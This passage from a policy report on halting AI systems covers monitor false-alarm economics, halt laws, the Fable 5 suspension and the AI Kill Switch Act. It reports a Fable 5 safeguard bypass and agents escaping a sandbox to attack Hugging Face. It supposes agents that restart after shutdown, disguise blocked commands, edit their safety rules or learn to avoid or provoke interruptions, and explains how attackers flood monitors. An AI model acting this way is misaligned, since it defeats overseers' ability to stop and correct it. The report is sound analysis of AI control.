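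The share of wrong notices matters because frequent complainants will sometimes be wrong. A charity that gets ten notices wrong out of 5,000 is a useful source, whereas somebody who gets ten wrong out of eleven probably isn't. But the eleventh notice may report a real crime, and a platform that has suspended the sender will not process it. An abuser can also open a new account, so the rule works best against people who want to keep their identity.

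An AI provider that receives complaints about a customer's agent could adopt a similar rule with one change. It could keep reading a suspended complainant's complaints, rather than ignoring them, but require other evidence before halting anything in response.

### The alarm example under attack

A flood of false alarms can make a good monitor useless for automatic halts. In the invented example of the larger company, the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of safe hours, and 8.3% of its alarms are correct. That is well above the 2% needed to break even on a halt that costs $40,000 and would prevent $2 million of harm.

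If attackers learn to imitate the trigger and raise the false-alarm rate to 10% of safe hours, the monitor still raises 90 correct alarms over 100,000 hours, but false alarms increase from 999 to 9,990. Only about 0.9% of alarms (90/10,080) are then correct. Ignoring an alarm would now cost about $18,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for a halt, so halting automatically costs more than it saves.

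The attackers don't need to raise the false-alarm rate to 10%. The company breaks even when the 90 correct alarms make up 2% of the total. That happens at 4,500 alarms, 4,410 of them false, or a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%.

The table shows what different policies would cost over a year of 8,760 hours, assuming that the engineer always reaches the right answer. As before, her ten-minute check costs $500 and lets 5% of the harm occur. The second monitor is as accurate as the original was before the attack, its errors are independent, and the attackers cannot reach it.

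| Policy | Halts a year | Cost of halts and checks | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, halt on every alarm | 95 | $3.8 million | $15.8 million |
| Under attack, halt on every alarm | 883 | $35.3 million | $15.8 million |
| Under attack, have an engineer check each alarm first | 8 | $0.8 million | $15.0 million |
| Under attack, halt only if a second monitor agrees | 16 | $0.6 million | $14.2 million |

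On these figures, the engineer is the better choice by about $700,000 a year. Her checks would take only 147 hours in total, provided the alarms are spread out. If the attackers send fifty at once, more of the harm will occur before she reaches the real hazard. The second monitor responds immediately and does not tire, but it raises the share of hazards the company misses from 10% to 19%.

The second monitor also has to be one that the attackers can't trigger. About 45% of alarms are correct when both monitors agree. If the attackers can trigger both at once, only 0.8% are correct, and the company gains no protection from the second monitor.

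Ignoring the alarms would be the worst response to a thief, who could flood the company with false alarms for a month, wait for it to turn off the automatic halt, and then steal the money. The calculation above leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that hazards are as rare during the attack as before it. If a flood of alarms means that a hazard is three times as likely, about 2.6% of alarms are correct, and halting is worthwhile again. The company should therefore treat a sudden rise in alarms as evidence of a hazard and find out who is causing it.

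### Which defences can silence a true alarm

A defence against false alarms can also block a true one. The table compares five common defences on this point.

| Defence | Who can still get past it | Could it silence a true alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Someone with a stolen or copied key | Yes, if the person who sees the danger has no key |
| Narrow halts | Someone who wants to stop exactly the part that the halt covers | Rarely, but part of the hazard may continue |
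| A second independent signal | Someone who can imitate both signals | Yes, if the second signal misses the hazard or an attacker disables it |
| Limits per source | Someone with many identities | Yes, if an attacker uses up an honest source's limit |
| Penalties afterwards | Someone whom the authorities cannot identify or reach | Yes, if honest people are afraid of being punished |

Commands that take effect automatically need authentication. Perez argues that an agent should check who sent a stop command and whether that person may give it before obeying. But the check only shows that the sender has the right key, so the company has to replace keys regularly and cancel lost ones. It should also keep a way to report danger without a key, so that it can hear from people who have no login, such as a supplier who receives a strange email from its invoice agent.

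An attacker can use per-source limits on alarms against the people those limits are meant to protect. Suppose the company accepts three alarms a day from its warehouse, and an attacker sends three false ones in the warehouse's name. If the company discards the next one, it may lose a real report from the warehouse. It should verify the sender before counting an alarm towards the limit, and pass any extra alarms to a person instead of discarding them.

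Penalties work only when someone can find the offender, so they suit a prankster on a train better than a criminal abroad. Under London's "reasonable cause" test, Greater Anglia's sleepy passengers might deserve a small fine, but someone who smelled smoke and was mistaken would not.

Of the five, narrow halts strike the best balance, because they let a company respond to weak evidence without giving an attacker much. The invoice company could act on any report, even an anonymous one, by holding payments to the supplier concerned while a clerk investigates. Halting all payments would need either an authenticated order from a trained employee or two signals from separate systems.

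## Halts required or ordered by governments

A government can stop an AI system by ordering the company to halt it, without faking an alarm. The company usually has to comply before it can contest the order.

Some laws require a company to have a working stop control, such as the continuous brakes that Congress required on railways in 1893. Others let an official decide when someone must use that control. Each kind of law is weak without the other, because a company with a good control but no obligation to use it can leave a dangerous system running, and an official who can only order a crude shutdown may stop far more than the danger requires.

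Such laws are still rare. Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of the forty AI laws, standards and policies he surveyed.

### The European and Korean rules

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state, but the article does not oblige those people to interrupt it.

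Two other articles require companies to act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer can stop its own use at once, even though it may know little about the model.

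Articles 79 to 82 contain the power to order a halt, which belongs to the national authorities that check products on the market:

| Article | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 79 | An authority evaluates a system it suspects of being dangerous. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and can then ban or restrict it nationally |
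| 80 | An authority can do much the same when a provider has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk |
| 81 | If another member state objects to a national ban within three months, or the European Commission doubts that it is lawful, the Commission has six months to decide whether it is justified |
| 82 | An authority can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous |

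An AI agent that is emptying bank accounts could do a lot of damage in fifteen working days, but the authority can set a shorter deadline. General EU product law, which the Act adopts here, also requires the authority to give its reasons and normally to allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear from the company afterwards.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The powers in Articles 79 to 82 are in a different chapter and appear to have kept their original start date of August 2026, but the authorities will have few breaches to act on until the duties apply.

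One provision of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the science ministry publish safety measures for AI services, including a way to stop a service urgently from outside. It also lets the head of a government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or health. The company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse. This exception could protect a hospital that needs the service, but a reluctant company could also use it to delay the shutdown while the danger continues.

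### How far an agency can go without a court

American safety law gives different agencies very different powers to stop dangerous work:

| Agency | What it can do alone | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Warn workers and their employer of an imminent danger | Only a court can order a halt. An order made without notice to the employer lasts at most five days |
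| Environmental Protection Agency, under the Clean Air Act | Order a halt when a lawsuit would be too slow | The order ends after sixty days unless the agency sues in that time. It then lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Ground an aircraft model | It must begin a proceeding immediately, but the order needs no end date |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | Order people out of a dangerous part of a mine | The order lasts until the danger has passed, and the operator can challenge it |

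Requiring a court order protects an employer from a mistaken inspector, but the danger continues while officials seek one. The workplace law partly compensates by letting workers sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek an order. This provision is unusual because most safeguards on public power guard against needless halts rather than failures to order necessary ones.

The mine inspector can act alone because the danger is often immediate and he can see it. An AI system may do harm just as quickly, but an official may be unable to judge the hazard without the company's logs. The Clean Air Act seems the best model here, since the agency can act on limited evidence but must go to court to keep the halt in place for months.

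### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped Fable 5 for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations. The government had no law designed for stopping an AI model, but on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

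The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic cut off everybody because it faced these penalties and could not reliably check its users' nationality.

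The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that tried the model about once a minute and published its log under the same title. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's error message directed users to Opus 4.8, an earlier model, as a fallback.

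Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that businesses could lose access to the models even if their American staff posed no problem. It advises customers to look for software that calls the models automatically, and to check their own policies and contracts before sending the work to another model.

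The order restricted who could use Fable 5, whatever they used it for, so the graded controls that engineers usually recommend would not have narrowed this halt. Anthropic could have disabled the model's work on cybersecurity, but this would not have met the order's terms. An official who wants a narrow halt has to define it in terms the company can carry out.

### Who reported the bypass

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing two people familiar with Amazon, say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other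 developers.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning to raise concerns. It does not name them, so readers cannot judge whether they were worried customers or competitors who hoped to gain from a halt.

Amazon's interests conflicted. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if Anthropic was harmed. But it also builds competing models, and as a large cloud company it would suffer if attackers used Fable 5 against its customers. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

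Amazon's report may have been proper. A company that finds a dangerous flaw should tell the developer, and it may also need to tell the government. But an agency should record who reported a hazard and what they stand to gain from a halt, then have someone with nothing to gain check the finding.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government has not published its findings. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern, and officials provided evidence of the bypass only verbally. The government's reasons are therefore known mainly from officials and others who spoke to reporters anonymously.

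An official told Axios that no other model posed the same threat, because none matched Mythos's capabilities. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic should have fixed the bypass or paused access, but had dismissed it as an isolated problem. Anthropic itself had described the hacking abilities of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, so the concern was plausible.

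There were also older worries about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of trusted users after officials approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

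The most serious allegation is that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Fortune attributes this to a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. If true, it would be a strong reason for an urgent halt, but the government has published no evidence for it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, known flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a general bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

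Anthropic had commercial reasons to play down the problem, but its account has some support from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She read Amazon's findings, which Anthropic had shown her, and told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". If Anthropic is right about the other models, halting Fable 5 alone would have achieved little, unless officials knew of a danger not in the report.

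The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said that at 1 p.m. officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source says the demand came without earlier warning. Neither side has published a record that would settle this, which is a good reason for officials to put such demands in writing.

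### The power the government borrowed

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

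The second ground fits poorly with an order that covered foreigners from every country, including American allies. Both grounds also raise the question of whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's files. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that authority yet.

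Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument the government could make for treating access to a model as an export. A foreign developer could ask the model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which might eventually transfer some of the technology. The essay disputes this argument because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code.

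On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than a court would normally decide such a case.

### The return in stages

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. This was reasonable because the trusted partners were known organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, whereas anybody could use Fable 5.

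Anthropic then trained its new classifier to block the known bypass. It also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, says the model was offline for 18 days.

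The government published no condition for ending the halt. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, though many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. The government eventually accepted a fix for the known problem and closer cooperation. This outcome was sensible, but Anthropic and its customers could not have known beforehand what the government would accept.

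At about the same time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements. A request is quicker than an order and easier to withdraw. However, it leaves no decision for a court to review, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best model may not feel free to refuse.

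### What the Fable 5 record shows about misuse

Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute because Anthropic had tried to bar the Pentagon from using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the separate lawsuit over those measures, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the administrative record behind them "slim".

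In the June directive, the government also singled out one company, relied on an unusual reading of the law and kept its evidence secret. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic might have done the same.

But a government that was alarmed and had no better law to use might do the same. The warning came from an outside company with a large stake in Anthropic, and the models had unusual capabilities. The government had approved a list of foreign users a few weeks earlier, which would be odd if it only wanted to hurt the company. It also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and it lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

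The record therefore shows a poor process but does not prove a dishonest motive. The public also cannot judge whether the halt was needed without seeing the evidence about the hazard. If officials had good evidence, publishing a summary would have answered many of their critics.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require AI systems to be built with a way to stop them and would let the government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9917. The text published by Lieu's office is stamped July 13, so the introduced version may differ in small ways.

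The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, so coverage could widen without a new vote in Congress.

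Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including slowing a system, disabling one capability and moving essential work to a backup. It would have to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

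The power to order a halt is narrower than the duty to prepare for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it | None | An agent restarts itself after its operator ends it |
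| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Agents sell shares by mistake and cause heavy losses |
| A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | None | An agent disguises a blocked command |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None | An agent changes its safety rules without permission |

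Three of these require no harm. Agents disguise commands and stray from their instructions fairly often, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find a qualifying incident. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown over a trivial one, but under the bill the Secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate.

Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

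The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The $20 million maximum is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay rather than obey, in which case the department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

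The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting a system, and it provides no compensation. An order could therefore keep a system off indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it.

### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face and claims that the bill addresses the problems both caused. The bill's text does not clearly support that claim in either case.

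The Secretary probably could not have issued an order over the weakness Amazon found in Fable 5, because it would not have counted as a covered incident. A malicious user might exploit the weakness, but the model had not committed sabotage or pursued its own goal, and nobody has shown that the weakness caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the same announcement that the bill would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the part about technical preparation, but an order requires an incident that has already happened.

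It is harder to say whether the bill covers the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, which looks like a loss of control, but the incident began in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and adds that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

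The bill defines a covered system by the cost of the computing that went into it, so the model may be covered even though it was unreleased. OpenAI could qualify as a covered company through its other products. The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, because the bill's definition of red-teaming includes such an environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

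Congress could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. A company could then provoke dangerous behaviour safely during tests, but it could not claim the exemption once its agents entered somebody else's computers.

Even a clear definition would not have stopped this attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, the Secretary would not have known which company to order to halt. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is useful for an investigation but too long for an emergency.

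### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors' strongest argument is that the government will try to stop dangerous models anyway. Without a suitable law, it has to use one written for another purpose, as their announcement says it did with Fable 5. A dedicated law would at least define who can give the order and how the company can challenge it. Supporters add that no American law requires developers to keep a working shutdown control, and that customers may trust AI more if such a control exists.

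Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The Hugging Face case supports his argument. He also fears that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and that the rules will hold back American developers but not Chinese ones. Both are possible, but a basic shutdown control is a modest requirement for companies that earn at least $500 million from their models.

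His concern about abuse is more serious. He considers a government switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. People use language models to read and write about politics, so a government that can turn one off can also interfere with speech. Reason reports that Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010, partly because of this concern. The bill's required incidents offer some protection, but less than they could, because three of the four have no minimum level of harm.

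Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the kill switch with the companies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). This avoids political misuse but does nothing about a company that refuses to stop. In Perez's study of AI incidents, a lack of outside authority was the most common obstacle to a halt. Bill Gates says in the FOX 13 report that a kill switch is "not enough" and calls for continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring would complement the bill, since an official cannot order a halt until somebody notices the danger.

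By October 19, the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He could reintroduce it in the next House, which the Democrats will control.

A competing bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a powerful model before release, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a halt stays in force if the government does not respond. The rules for drug trials make the same distinction between a trial that has not started and one already on hold.

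### What a court can do about a bad order

In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a company did reach a court in time to challenge a government halt, the 2010 drilling moratorium. The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April of that year. At the end of May, the Department of the Interior stopped work on 33 exploratory wells, and Hornbeck, a company that served the rigs, sued.

On June 22, a federal judge blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the disaster was grave, but found that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all 33 wells, or why the ban began at a depth of 500 feet. The department's report had also given the impression that outside experts supported the moratorium, though several publicly opposed it.

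The court ruled in less than four weeks, which is fast for a court, but the ruling did not get the rigs working again for long. The Interior Secretary announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and he did so on July 12, this time defining the ban by type of equipment and giving more evidence and reasons. The department lifted the moratorium in October, several weeks early.

The lawsuit was useful even though the halt continued, because the court forced the department to produce better reasons. The court may also have been right to let the department try again. A judge reviewing a safety order usually asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. If judges could permanently forbid a halt because the first explanation was poor, a badly written order could leave people exposed to a real danger.

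The case also shows two limits of judicial review. First, an agency determined to keep a system off can replace a defective order faster than a company can bring a new case. Second, even a quick ruling may come too late. If the Fable 5 case had moved at the speed of *Hornbeck*, the court would have ruled after the model had returned. A court could grant a temporary order within days, but judges are often reluctant to do this when the government cites national security and the evidence is secret.

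### Safeguards that need not delay an urgent halt

Courts often review halt orders late, so much of the protection against misuse has to be in the law that grants the power to issue them. Six safeguards are worth considering, but each can slow an urgent halt if it applies before the order takes effect, so most should apply afterwards.

| Safeguard | Misuse it limits | How it could delay a halt | How to avoid the delay |
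|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Singling out one company | Officials argue over whether a new hazard fits | Allow a very short order for hazards that nobody foresaw |
| Written reasons | Hiding the real motive | Lawyers spend hours on the wording | Require a few sentences at once and the rest within days |
| Proportionality | Using a small fault to stop a whole service | Engineers search for the narrowest measure | Halt broadly if necessary, then narrow the order the next day |
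| Expiry | Keeping a system off after the danger has passed | Officials save the order until they have more evidence | Allow renewal on new evidence |
| Fast appeal | Leaving an unlawful order in place | An appeal suspends the order | Keep the halt in force until the appeal is decided |
| Compensation | Careless or spiteful orders | Officials fear the bill | Pay from a central fund, and only for unreasonable orders |

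Published criteria would have helped most in the Fable 5 dispute. The government claimed that the model was uniquely dangerous, and Anthropic claimed that other models could do the same things. If they had agreed on a test, an independent party could have run it on several models and compared the results. Anthropic says it has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of bypasses. These companies have the expertise, but they have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should have outsiders check it.

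A government's reasons for a halt are harder to publish when they depend on intelligence, and describing a serious bypass could help attackers use it. The government could still publish the type of hazard and the conditions for restarting, and give the technical evidence to the company and to an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

Keeping a halt proportionate depends on officials and engineers cooperating. If Commerce had asked Anthropic on June 12 which restrictions it could apply within an hour, the two might have agreed to disable certain functions instead of withdrawing the model. Such talks should not be a precondition for an order, because a company could use them to stall. If the parties cannot agree by a fixed time, the broader order should take effect.

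An expiry date limits the damage from a bad order even if nobody appeals. The Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit may be too long for a widely used model, since Fable 5 was back in 18 days. A halt of a week or two, with court approval required for anything longer, would probably give investigators enough time to find out whether the concern was real.

Appeals should go to someone other than the official who ordered the halt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company first asks the same Secretary to reconsider, and may receive no answer. It can go straight to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Congress could require an initial hearing within a week. The bill also doesn't let customers appeal, although a hospital or a small software company may lose more from a halt than the provider.

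Having to pay compensation makes an agency take the cost of a halt seriously, but it can easily make the agency too reluctant to order one. In a hypothetical case, officials see a 30% chance of a hazard that would do $1 billion of harm, and a halt would cost the provider $100 million. They should order the halt, because the expected harm of $300 million exceeds that cost. But if their agency must compensate the provider whenever no hazard turns up, it faces an expected bill of $70 million, while the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Officials might reasonably worry about their budget and wait.

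Paying compensation only for orders that were unreasonable on the evidence available at the time reduces this problem. London's "reasonable cause" test for passenger alarms follows the same principle. The agency would then pay nothing for honest mistakes, but an innocent provider and its customers would bear the loss. If a halt is very expensive, the government could cover part of that loss from general funds, so that the agency doesn't have to weigh it against its own budget.

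## Testing the mechanism and auditing its use

A stop that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. Suppliers complain within days if the invoice agent loses its connection to the bank, but if the director's login to the bank expires, nobody notices until she tries to suspend the midnight queue. By then the provider may also have given the agent a second route to the bank, and the clerk who knew how to order a halt may have left. Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen, because the company has changed since the stop was set up.

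### How often to test

A test turns a hidden failure into a visible one that somebody can repair. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, has a simplified formula for how much this helps. Let *r* be the rate of hidden failures and *T* the time between tests. The average chance that the stop fails when somebody needs it is about

*r* × *T* / 2.

Just after a test the chance is zero. It then rises steadily to about *r* × *T* just before the next test, so the average is half of that. If the stop develops one hidden failure in ten years, *r* is 0.1 a year:

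| Time between tests | Chance of failure just before the next test | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 5% |
| Three months | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| One month | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that *r* × *T* is small, and that a halt is equally likely to be needed at any time. It also assumes that each test finds every failure, that the company repairs each failure at once, and that testing breaks nothing. When *r* × *T* is large, the formula gives too high a figure. For a stop that nobody tests for ten years, it gives an average of 50%, but the true figure is about 37%, because a stop that has already failed cannot fail again.

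Two of these assumptions fit software badly. Software usually breaks when somebody changes something, not through wear as a valve does, so the company should test the stop after every update to the agent or the bank's service as well as on a regular schedule. A thief also chooses when to strike and may disable the stop first, in which case the company can't use the average to estimate its chances.

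Incomplete tests are a more common problem. Suppose the company's monthly test only checks that the agent's password stops working, and that this reveals four failures in five. The rest, which occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, go unnoticed until somebody does a thorough test. If that takes five years, they add 0.02 × 5 / 2, or 5%, to the average chance of failure. The monthly tests would then protect the company no better than a thorough test once a year. Combining the monthly tests with a yearly thorough one would bring the average down to about 1.3%.

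Testing also costs money because it interrupts the agent. In an invented example, each test costs £150, the company needs to halt the agent once a year, and a failed halt costs £20,000. Including the expected harm from failed halts, yearly tests cost £1,150 a year and monthly tests cost about £1,880. The total is lowest, at about £775, when the company tests every four or five months. If a failed halt would cost £2 million, the company should test every two weeks.

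### A drill for the invoice agent

A drill tests both the controls and the people who have to decide to use them, while withdrawing a password tests only the controls. Because the director is one of the people being tested, the head of internal audit should call the drill. She tells only the bank and one senior manager in advance.

On a quiet afternoon, she gives the agent five doctored invoices. Each names a new bank account that secretly belongs to the company, so the company gets back any money the agent pays. IT staff exempt these five invoices from the rule that would hold them. The drill ends when the agent is back at work. The limits below are invented, and a real company should base its own on how fast the harm would grow.

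| What the auditor times or checks | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| From the first bad payment entering the queue to an alarm | Two hours |
| From the alarm to an order to halt | 15 minutes, even if the director is away |
| From the order to the agent's last successful request to the bank | One minute |
| From the order to a full account of payments in progress | Two hours |
| Whether the agent is still off an hour later | No server has restarted it |
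| The fallback | Clerks pay ten urgent invoices correctly and telephone the supplier whose account has changed |
| The restart | Reviewers approve a repaired version and reject a faulty one |

The auditor should write down the limits before the drill and mark it as failed if the company misses any of them. If six payments remain unexplained, the system has not reached a safe state, even if it halted quickly.

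Testing the fallback takes at least half a day, because clerks can keep up almost any pace for an hour. The company assumed they could pay 30 invoices a day. If they manage only 18 in the drill, the backlog will grow by 102 a day instead of 90. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. The clerks can run that test during the same drill. He also argues that an authority should be able to act without relying on the systems it may order stopped. This applies to the director too, whose order may never arrive if it goes through an inbox that the agent sorts.

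To test the restart, a manager first tries to switch the agent on with one signature too few, which should fail. The provider then supplies two versions in a test environment, one repaired and one still faulty, without telling the reviewers which is which. Reviewers who approve both are careless, and those who reject both would keep a safe system off.

Staff who suspect a drill may dismiss a real alarm, much as the staff at La Porte attributed real gas alarms to the repair work. The company should therefore agree on a phrase that means "this is real", and anyone who hears it should treat the drill as over. The company should also rehearse on paper, then on a copy of the system, before running a drill that interrupts live payments. A manager might use repeated drills to stall the agent, so only the auditor should be able to schedule them.

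After each drill, somebody has to fix what went wrong, and the next drill should repeat the steps that failed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models have a permanent team to maintain these procedures, like the security operations centres that monitor company networks around the clock. A company with two clerks can probably manage with one named person spending a few hours on this each month.

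### What an agent may learn from being stopped

Halts and drills can also change the behaviour of an agent that is still learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and a halt usually reduces that reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing for the trip. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the person has accidentally taught the robot to stay indoors.

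A system that is still learning might also disable the stop button, or seek interruptions if they raise its score. Suppose the provider keeps training the invoice agent on how many invoices it pays per hour. If clerks tend to halt the agent just after it reports an unusual account, reporting lowers its score, and it may learn to report less. If the score excludes time spent halted and clerks clear the difficult invoices during that time, the agent may learn to provoke halts whenever difficult invoices arrive.

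Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's actions, whereas the warehouse robot treated it as part of the task, just as it treated the rain.

Whether this works depends on how the learner estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the reward it has just received to the value of the best action available next:

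*reward* + *γ* × (value of the best next action),

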